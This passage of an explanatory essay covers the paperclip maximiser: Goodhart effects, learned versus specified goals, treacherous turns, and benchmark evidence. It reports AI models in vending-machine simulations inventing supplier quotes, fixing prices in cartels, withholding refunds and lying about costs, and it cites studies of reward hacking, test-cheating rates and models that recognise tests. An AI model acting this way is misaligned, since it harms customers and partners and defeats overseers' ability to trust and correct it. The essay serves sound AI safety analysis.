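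Extremal Goodhart matters most for a powerful maximiser, which seeks out extreme values. In a cool country, years of weather records would show a strong correlation between warmer days and more pleasant ones. But a machine told to make the temperature as high as possible would improve the weather only up to about 25 degrees, then keep heating the country until people died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a correlation among past outcomes does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise what people want. It adds that not every measure becomes harmful when people optimise it.

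Whether more optimisation helps depends partly on where very high scores come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats a score as the real value of an option plus an error, and compares how often each is extreme. If real value varies more widely than error, choosing the highest score keeps working. For example, if some charities do a thousand times more good than others and the estimates are accurate to within 5%, the top-rated charity is an excellent choice. If extreme errors are more common than extreme value, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimisation achieves nothing or makes matters worse.

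Carlsmith applies the argument informally to a powerful AI. A weak search considers familiar options, which mostly score about the same under a correct objective and a slightly wrong one. A powerful search considers far more options, most of them unlike anything people have seen. If the scores of these unfamiliar options are unrelated to their real value, the highest-scoring option will probably be no better than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. He does not think the argument is conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the two objectives stop giving similar scores.

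Cross and colleagues use a railway junction to show that a machine can cause a disaster even if it disagrees with people about only one outcome. Two trains approach a pair of switches with four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes the trains crash, 0. The machine agrees about the first three but gives the crash a 1, so it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of possible states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong score can be enough for a maximiser to bring about the worst outcome. The more states people consider perfect, the more errors they can tolerate.

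This theorem shows that a disastrous objective could pass a strict test, not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose exactly one of the four scores is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the wrong score could be anything from 0 to 1. The machine would then choose the crash only one time in forty.

The risk grows quickly with the number of options. A railway with twenty switches has more than a million settings. Suppose people value none of them above 0.9, and the machine has random scores for 1% of them. About ten thousand of its scores are then wrong, and roughly a thousand of those are above 0.9. The highest-scoring setting is almost certainly one of these errors, even though the machine's scores match people's for 99% of the settings. If most settings cause a crash, the machine will probably choose a crash. This calculation assumes that errors are random and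 can be large. A machine whose scores were all off by no more than 0.01 would do almost no harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective, based only on outcomes, will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A less capable machine with the same objective could be useful. The paper therefore traces this kind of disaster to competence. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, where it can do little harm, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world.

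That partly answers Grace's question about how close is close enough. The answer assumes that the machine knows its environment and finds the best plan for its objective. It also assumes that pursuing an unrelated objective perfectly would almost always end badly. Anyone who thinks most objectives leave plenty of room for people will reject the second assumption.

### Treating means as ends

The paperclip maximiser's final goal is something people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a much slighter confusion of means and ends can be just as damaging. Its opening example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

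Their main example is a world with three states, illustrated here with invented figures. On an ordinary day, a machine earns nothing and has a 1% chance of moving on to a day of preparation. It loses 1 point on the preparation day and reaches success the next day, which earns 1,000 points. It then returns to ordinary days. A full round takes 102 days on average and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 a day.

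The machine can also stay in preparation indefinitely. Suppose its objective mistakenly awards 10 points for each day of preparation. A full round then earns 1,010 points in 102 days, or about 9.9 a day, while endless preparation earns 10 a day. The machine therefore prepares forever and never succeeds. Under the correct objective, it loses a point a day, which is the worst possible result. Grace wrote that she could not describe a slight difference in objectives that would be catastrophic. In this example, the error is 11 points for each day of preparation, and success is worth 1,000.

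A machine could easily pick up this mistake from people's choices. People choose to prepare because they expect success to follow, but a common way of learning objectives from choices assumes that people care only about the rewards they have already received. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps, this method learns to reward a state for how promising it is, even with unlimited data. More data, which Grace expects to bring a machine's values closer to people's, cannot correct a mistaken assumption about why people choose as they do.

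The damage depends on two features of the environment: the machine can't often return to the states people really want, and it can easily stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complicated settings. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI agent with a learned objective climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

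Another imagined case is an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value each successful minute might keep asking for just one, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. Its makers could correct that mistake once they noticed it, but the AI might then settle on some other step short of a cure.

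## Did the designers ask for the wrong thing, or did the machine learn a different one?

The AI therapist that stops short of a cure learns its bad objective from people's choices. In the best-known version of the paperclip story, which goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper, programmers build the wrong goal into the machine more directly, so the story is about outer misalignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he had inner misalignment in mind, which would be harder to prevent because people could choose an excellent goal and still get a machine that doesn't have it.

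### What Yudkowsky says he meant

In December 2018 Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he had imagined a superintelligence whose utility function "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". A tiny molecular structure resembling a paperclip happened to score highest per gram under that function. In another Twitter exchange in October 2022, he complained that people misunderstood the example, and he called the lesson they took from it "false and not valuable".

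The words "per gram" explain why his paperclips are so small. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, and a gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms. If the machine counts a shape made of a thousand atoms as a paperclip, it can make about 10¹⁹ of them from the metal in one office paperclip. Any goal that awards one point per object favours the smallest object that still counts. Yudkowsky compares this to people buying biscuits for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars so that they have money left for more fun.

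LessWrong's editors renamed their entry "Squiggle Maximizer". A squiggle is a small pattern that means nothing to people. Multicore and colleagues explain in a historical note that many readers had thought the story was about an AI instructed to make paperclips. Some users objected to the new name because they thought a machine told to make paperclips was a different idea with its own lesson, and a good story for newcomers even if nobody expected it to happen.

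Much of the entry still fits the old name better. It concludes that people would have to program a safe AI with human values, or with the goal of inferring them. That is good advice for designers who might otherwise choose the wrong goal, but it doesn't help if the machine ends up with a different goal from the one they chose.

The early documents don't confirm Yudkowsky's memory of what he meant. His March 2003 message leaves out how the machine got its goal. But Bostrom's paper doesn't quite match the popular version either, because nobody in it asks for paperclips.

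### Asking for ten paperclips

Suppose somebody asks a very powerful machine for ten paperclips, and the machine takes the words of the request as its goal. It might use up a continent making sure that it had made ten. The owner could add to the request that the machine must spend no more than five pounds, stop at noon and hurt nobody. Each addition would change what the machine did, so a careful enough request might be safe.

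In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't reach his mother, who is trapped in a burning building. He sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The owner also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog dies in the rescue, but he would never think to list all this in advance.

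Now suppose the machine's makers trained it on millions of errands and gave it a high score whenever it brought the right thing, but it learned the goal of making squiggles instead. It brings exactly ten paperclips when asked for ten, and a loaf of bread when asked for a loaf, because satisfied people keep it running and trust it with more. Once it no longer needs anyone's approval, it makes squiggles, whatever the last request was.

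Rewording the request can't help here. If the owner adds "and hurt nobody", the machine learns something about what its owner would disapprove of, but its own goal stays the same. Its makers would have to change how they trained it, find a way to inspect its goals, or keep it too weak to resist being switched off.

Evolution is the usual example of how this can happen. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and company, and many of them use contraception. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists an obvious objection among the questions the chapter covers: if the wrong goal is a disadvantage in training, why doesn't training remove it? Training can remove a goal only if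 the goal affects the score. The squiggle machine brings the loaf just as reliably as a machine whose goal is to be helpful, so both get full marks.

A single plan can fail in both ways. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has proposed building an AI that cares about truth. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training a young AI to speak plainly has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence. Even if the training did make it care about truth, they argue, the result would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths.

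### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Many people's first objection is that a superintelligence clever enough to take over the world would surely realise that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want to be killed to make them.

Bostrom raises this objection himself in *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make people happy, and which does so by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI, he writes, "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, rather than as the programmers intended. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only to serve that goal, for example by hiding its plans from them.

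The answer also applies to inner misalignment. A squiggle maximiser could know more about human wishes than any person does and use all of that knowledge to keep people cooperative.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that this reading was false and that the essay is about how complicated human values are, which matters for what people must get a superintelligence to want. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI.

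The objection is stronger when it concerns timing. In 2014 Bostrom described a programmer trying to give an AI the goal of promoting happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it in mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. The AI might later work out what happiness really is, but by then it could be too powerful for anyone to correct. Language models, however, learn a rich concept of happiness from human writing while they are still weak enough for people to retrain, so designers can use that concept when they specify a goal. One critic who makes this argument against Bostrom doesn't think it makes AI safe by default. He thinks a problem that nobody knew how to approach even in principle has become merely tricky.

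Language models also usually do what people mean. Someone who asks one to order ten paperclips doesn't have to rule out extreme ways of getting them. This counts heavily against the version of the story in which a machine carries out a careless request literally.

A model's ability to understand requests counts less against outer misalignment in general, because a request is not the model's training objective. Designers set that objective earlier, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic tests. If people rate flattery highly, a model can learn to flatter even if it understands every request.

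People disagree more about whether good behaviour is also evidence against inner misalignment. Some critics argue that those who expected AI to be hard to control should now be more optimistic, because language models follow instructions as well as understand them, and generally let people shut them down. Defenders reply that Bostrom predicted AI systems would seem safer as they became cleverer, until one was strong enough to turn on its makers. He called this a treacherous turn, and it doesn't always require pretence. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy might sincerely try to please him for years, and change its methods only when it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in his brain.

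This reply protects the theory but makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, since a dangerous machine might behave well too. It is still some evidence, because a machine with a strange goal would have to recognise that obedience served that goal, and never slip up. Suppose a safe machine would behave well in 95% of tests and a dangerous one in 80%. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after one good result, lower the chance of danger from 50% to about 46%, which is only slightly reassuring. Defenders also used to say that language models' obedience proved little because the models barely acted as agents, but that argument has weakened as models have taken on longer tasks with less supervision.

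### Would a learned goal look like squiggles?

A machine could learn the wrong goal without learning one as empty as making squiggles. Its goal might be to hold conversations, to solve puzzles, or to do a mix of things as complicated as what any person wants. In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a case for expecting squiggles. He did not endorse it, but was trying to put Yudkowsky's idea into terms that made sense to him.

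His argument starts from the idea that intelligence is largely about finding patterns, which let a mind describe the world more briefly. Someone who knows the law of gravity doesn't need to memorise where every thrown ball landed. As AI systems become more intelligent, we should therefore expect their internal descriptions to become more compressed. If this also applies to their goals, the systems will drift towards the simplest goals available.

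Ngo suggests that the simplest goals have two features. The first is that they are decomposable, meaning the machine can score each part of the world separately and add up the results. Suppose the world has ten places, and each either contains a squiggle or is empty. A machine that counts squiggles needs only two numbers, one for a place with a squiggle and one for an empty place. If its goal could depend on any combination of places, it might need a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. Much of what people value depends on combinations. For example, nobody can score a friendship by looking at each friend separately.

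Simple goals also have a broad scope. The goal "as many squiggles as possible in this room" has to specify whether the doorway counts and what happens if somebody knocks down a wall. "As many as possible anywhere that light from here could reach" is far more ambitious, but its boundary is much simpler to define.

Training may not stop a machine's goals from drifting like this, even though squiggles earn no reward. Once a machine behaves well only to keep people's trust, its behaviour no longer depends much on its ultimate goals. A complicated goal and a simple one would then earn the same reward, and any pressure towards simplicity would favour the simple one. On this account, a machine could even start out with good goals and gradually lose them without ever acting differently.

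Ngo compares the process to a philosopher converting to utilitarianism. She begins by valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, then decides that they matter only because they promote happiness. She ends up wanting to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, which is a kind of squiggle to anyone who doesn't share her view.

The weakest step is from compressed knowledge to compressed goals. A system can store its knowledge more compactly without caring about fewer things. A superintelligence would have plenty of room for a complicated goal, and Ngo admits that he skips the question of which descriptions get compressed. Simplicity might also lead to a good outcome. For a system that already has a detailed idea of what people mean, "do what they mean" could be one of the shortest goals that fits its training, and it might settle on that goal before it had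 any reason to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky, whose idea Ngo was trying to reconstruct, also said the goal could be something other than squiggles, such as building giant mechanical clocks, so long as the result was equally worthless. When Ngo asked how likely it was that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles, Yudkowsky, who had never considered the question, guessed odds of three to one against, or a 25% chance. He added that this didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. An error of up to two orders of magnitude in those odds would put the probability anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%, so his estimate rules out very little.

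Ngo also asked whether the goals might be as complicated as a person's preferences about how to organise society. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if they were far more complicated. Training might create preferences faster than evolution and upbringing do in people, and some of those preferences might survive when the machine reflected on its goals.

The danger doesn't depend on the machine having a single goal. If it has sixteen goals and one is to make squiggles without limit, it still has a use for all the matter it can get. This assumes that none of the other fifteen involves people being alive and well. A machine that cared about people even slightly might set aside one planet for them and lose almost nothing, since it could still use the rest of the universe for squiggles.

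Other critics doubt that training produces anything like a goal in this sense. A system that writes software might learn the habits of a good programmer without ever searching for the action most likely to result in finished software. It would then never evaluate taking over the world as a way to finish the job.

### When nobody chooses or learns the goal

In Bostrom's original story of the uninhabited world, competition determines which agents survive and multiply, and the survivors behave as if somebody had told them to maximise output. This happens without anyone asking for the wrong thing, and no machine needs to learn a strange goal in training.

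Selection can produce results that nobody involved would have thought of. Yudkowsky gives the example of biologists who believed that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would come to restrain their breeding. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves. When researchers selected for groups with small populations in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, eating immature females in particular. This kept numbers down, and the cannibals left more offspring than animals that restrained their breeding would have.

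Training an AI is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes that raise the score. But a company that trains an AI chooses what to reward and can stop when it dislikes the result. Nobody has that control over a competitive economy, where the score is whether a firm stays in business.

Suppose a thousand firms sell paperclips, and each has a machine that understands a request for ten and cares about the customer. If that care costs money and customers won't pay extra for it, retraining one machine to care more about people would only put its owner out of business sooner.

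## Do today's AI systems behave like single-minded maximisers?

A single-minded maximiser would keep to one goal throughout a long task. It would lie, cheat or behave well depending only on which raised its score. Researchers have tested language models for this behaviour by giving them a number to increase or several goals to balance. Some models lie readily to raise the number, others given the same task do not, and many are too erratic to pursue any goal for long.

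### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business, and the models in the first version were so erratic that they could hardly count as maximisers. Its paper *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with the model's working memory filling up.

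The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

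Only the final bank balance counts towards the score. The opening instructions tell the model it will be "judged solely" on that balance, and Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a further instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise it. The balance is a proxy that leaves out most of what people want from a business, so a model can score higher by withholding refunds or lying to get discounts.

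In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon scores each one separately. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documents, the instructions for one of these tests threatened to shut down agents that made too little money.

### What the Claude models did for money

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,018, up from the previous best of $5,478. It invented rival quotes to push suppliers' prices down. Inc. reports that in the arena it organised a cartel that fixed the price of snacks and fizzy drinks at $2.50 and water at $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also invented quotes, and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers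 requested.

The next model, Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels and none of the deception seen in earlier models, though in one cartel it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also ran the business poorly, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, often leaving its machine mostly empty, and rewriting the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

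Andon thought that Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions to avoid the consequences. In one case it decided not to collude because it was risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for staying honest. The difference matters because a model that avoids collusion only to avoid a penalty has no reason to avoid it when nobody is checking.

Fable 5, which Andon tested in June 2026, partly returned to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared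 with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

Yet Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoided whatever was easiest to detect. A maximiser might well refuse for that reason. A model that had learned its standards from human writing might also refuse, since many people who would exaggerate a rival's offer while haggling would never file a false insurance claim.

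Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic said at release that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with competitors in the arena, while a GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six arena games it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. It lost the July round to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by about $7,000 to $7,400 according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

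By September the misconduct had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept lying to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. It claimed, for example, to have paid 95 cents for a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for each soft drink but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had just refused. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price.

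Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5's arithmetic meets the second test. A maximiser of the bank balance would also tell a lie that saves 35 cents a can, provided it expected to lose no money if caught.

### Honest models did well too

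OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer. But when each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 made $10,937 and GPT-5.5 made $7,524. Andon initially found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels, but it accepted no offers to collude in five later arena games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

Andon reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than any model before it. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The table gives average balances from the solo runs and conduct that Andon observed in either version of the test.

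| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes and joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes and paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
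| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes and organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds |

The models at the top and bottom of the table were honest with suppliers, and those in between were not. The table shows that an honest model could reach the second-highest balance Andon has reported. It doesn't show how honesty affects earnings, because the models also differ in how well they bargain and plan. GPT-6 Astra might have made more by lying. To measure the effect, somebody would have to run the same model with and without permission to lie.

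GPT-6 Astra's behaviour also counts against the idea that a model told to maximise one number becomes a maximiser of that number. It constantly had opportunities to win a discount with a false quote, and it didn't take them. Models with less commercial skill found that lying was profitable, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra refrained because it calculated otherwise.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest balance, $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It recognised that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it, including how the simulation assigns every product a reference price and a level of demand. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about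 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

### How far the instruction invites the behaviour

Telling a model to do whatever it takes, and that only its balance counts, is close to telling it to cheat. One defence of the Claude models is that they were playing a game. Honest people bluff at poker and betray each other in the board game Diplomacy, and people don't think worse of them for it.

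But poker players agree beforehand that bluffing is allowed, and nobody told the models that lying was part of this game. Many people would run the simulated machine honestly even if they knew it was fake and that only the money counted. A careful employee given the same instruction by a real manager would ask what "whatever it takes" covered. The models couldn't easily do that, because they had also been told that the company would provide no help or support.

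The wording can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra faced the same task and told the truth. A model's response to such an instruction also depends on its training. Nobody has published an experiment that gives each model several versions of the instruction, including one that asks it to make money honestly. Until someone does, the results show that several models will be dishonest when the instruction doesn't mention honesty, but not whether they would be dishonest when it asks for honesty.

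The models' beliefs about the test also make their behaviour harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If it was right, nobody lost anything, and it might pay a real customer promptly. But simulated and real customers both reach the model as a few lines of text, so a model that treats people well only when it thinks they are real will treat some real people badly by mistake.

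Vending-Bench is therefore only limited evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. It shows that skilled models sometimes sacrifice a value their objective leaves out for a small gain in that objective, as the theory of proxies predicts. The worst they can do in the test is cheat a simulated wholesaler, so it can't show whether any of them would seize resources or resist people who tried to stop it. Good behaviour in the test is also weaker evidence when a model is better at recognising tests.

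In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which removed some of the temptations of the vending machine. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2's businesses made eleven sales in total and lost about $203 each, and Gemini 4 Neon's made one sale and lost about $256 each.

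An agent that pursued only profit, and correctly expected its business to lose money, would have spent nothing and finished ahead of all fifteen. The models may have overestimated their ideas, and 77 hours is a short time to build a business. Either way, they were far less competent than the maximiser in the paperclip story.

### Forgetting the second goal

The vending machine comes with one number to maximise, so it can't show whether a model would turn into a maximiser when nobody had asked for one. Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested this in *BioBlue* (2025, revised in 2026), using four simple tasks that reward balance:

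- harvesting a resource that grows back, without exhausting it
- keeping one quantity close to a target as it drifts up and down, much as a body keeps its temperature steady
- keeping two quantities close to their targets at the same time
- increasing two quantities that have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns, so that neglecting either is wasteful

Each model did ten runs of every task, and each run lasted 100 steps. The models often began well and showed that they understood the task. Then, at no predictable point, some of them started increasing one quantity without limit. They ignored the target they had been keeping to, or neglected the second quantity entirely, and they rarely recovered. Some runs went well to the end, and the failures occurred mainly in tasks with more than one goal.

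This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the paperclip story, because the models were told to balance their goals and drifted into maximising. Pihlakas and co-authors concluded that language models may appear to balance several limited goals but still have an underlying bias towards a single unlimited one. They argue that the models were not just losing track of the task, because the failures went in a consistent direction.

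Repetition might also explain this behaviour. Language models learn to continue patterns, so a model that has increased the same quantity five times in a row might keep increasing it without having anything like a goal. Researchers could test this by starting a model partway through a run in which somebody had repeatedly lowered the quantity. If the model is just repeating earlier actions, it should keep lowering the quantity, but if it is biased towards maximising, it should start raising it.

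The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If three of the ten fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Newer models can keep far more complicated tasks going for a simulated year, so they may no longer fail in this way. The experiment still shows why long tests matter, because a tester who stopped after the first twenty steps could have missed the problem.

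### Learning to cheat

Nobody had trained those models to maximise the quantities in the tasks. In *Capability-Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* (2026), by contrast, researchers trained models for reward in four games, each built with a different loophole. In one, the score was a poor proxy for doing the task well, and in another the model could tamper with its own reward. Nobody told the models about the loopholes or encouraged them to cheat.

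The models consistently found and exploited the loopholes, scoring higher while doing the task less correctly or less safely. This is unsurprising, since training reinforces whatever raises the score. More worryingly, the models carried these exploits over to new tasks, and other models learned them by training on the first models' output.

A model that carries a trick from one game to another has learned something more general than the trick, such as a tendency to look for the easiest route to a high score. That tendency still falls short of pursuing a high score for its own sake. A student who has learned to guess what examiners like can use the skill in every subject without caring about marks once the exams are over. The games can show how a bad habit develops, but not what a much more capable model with that habit would do outside them.

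In early December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often models that people use cheat on their tasks, covering 25 scenarios where cheating is possible.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two Google models differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, so cheating is not a fixed feature of language models. A pure maximiser of the measured score would cheat whenever cheating raised its score and it expected to get away with it. The models at the top of the table mostly don't cheat, which suggests that they are not pure maximisers, unless they held back because they suspected that somebody was watching.

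Even an agent that cheats at the lowest rate, 0.8% of the time, has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks, if the tasks are independent and equally likely to prompt cheating. Cheating once on a piece of software may do little harm, but a system capable of taking over a power grid could do serious harm by cheating once.

### A hot mess

All these tests look for bad behaviour directed at a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal, as the paperclip maximiser does, or because they are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal.

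They separated the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average squared error into parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's incoherence:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

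Suppose someone asks three machines for 100 paperclips, four times each.

| Paperclips delivered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 104, 112, 104, 112 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The first and third machines are equally inaccurate. The first always makes ten too many, as if extra paperclips were its goal, while the third is as likely to make too few as too many.

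Hägele and colleagues applied the idea to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about how a model would behave if someone tried to change it or switch it off. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. This could be partly because hard questions need more thought, but the pattern also appeared in comparisons of longer and shorter attempts at the same question. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget made it slightly more coherent, so long deliberation may be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause.

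Larger models were generally more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

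From this they predict that advanced AI will fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. For instance, an AI meant to run a nuclear power station might get distracted and let it melt down. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but this isn't possible when an action can't be undone.

Critics object that the measure reveals little about whether a system pursues goals. A strong chess player might win every game with a different opening, so her moves would show high variance although her goal never changed. A paperclip maximiser that chose at random between equally good ways to take over a steelworks would also look incoherent if a researcher compared its methods rather than its results. Something with no goal can also show pure bias, such as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high.

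The ratio can also rise while a model becomes more reliable in every respect. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 25, and its successor has 4 and 16. The total error falls from 125 to 20, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Some critics therefore think the paper's summary overemphasised the finding that larger models can be more incoherent. They add that a wrong answer in a science quiz usually reflects a lack of knowledge, which has no bearing on how the model would act if it had a goal.

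Hägele and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a language model has to learn to behave like an optimiser. It produces one word or action after another, and most of the paths it could take don't lead steadily towards any goal. They expect this learning to get harder as systems and tasks become more complicated. On this view, a powerful AI that pursues one goal consistently through thousands of steps would be an engineering achievement, and we shouldn't expect one to appear by default. They don't claim to have ruled it out. They think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important, because the mistakes these cause remain when random ones average out.

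*The Hot Mess of AI* makes a reasonable argument about systems that nobody has trained to stay on course, but companies are working hard to train them to do so, because customers will pay for an agent that can finish a long job. In early 2025, every model Petersson tested had some runs that collapsed. By 2026, Andon Labs found that the best models worked at a steady rate for the whole simulated year. They had become more coherent even though the task was longer and harder, the opposite of what a simple extrapolation from the paper would suggest.

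## What could be asked for instead of a simple objective?

The better an AI agent is at sticking to its objective, the more depends on what that objective is. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to "make this number as large as possible". Most would restrain a single powerful machine but do little to stop competition from leaving the world uninhabited.

### Settling for good enough

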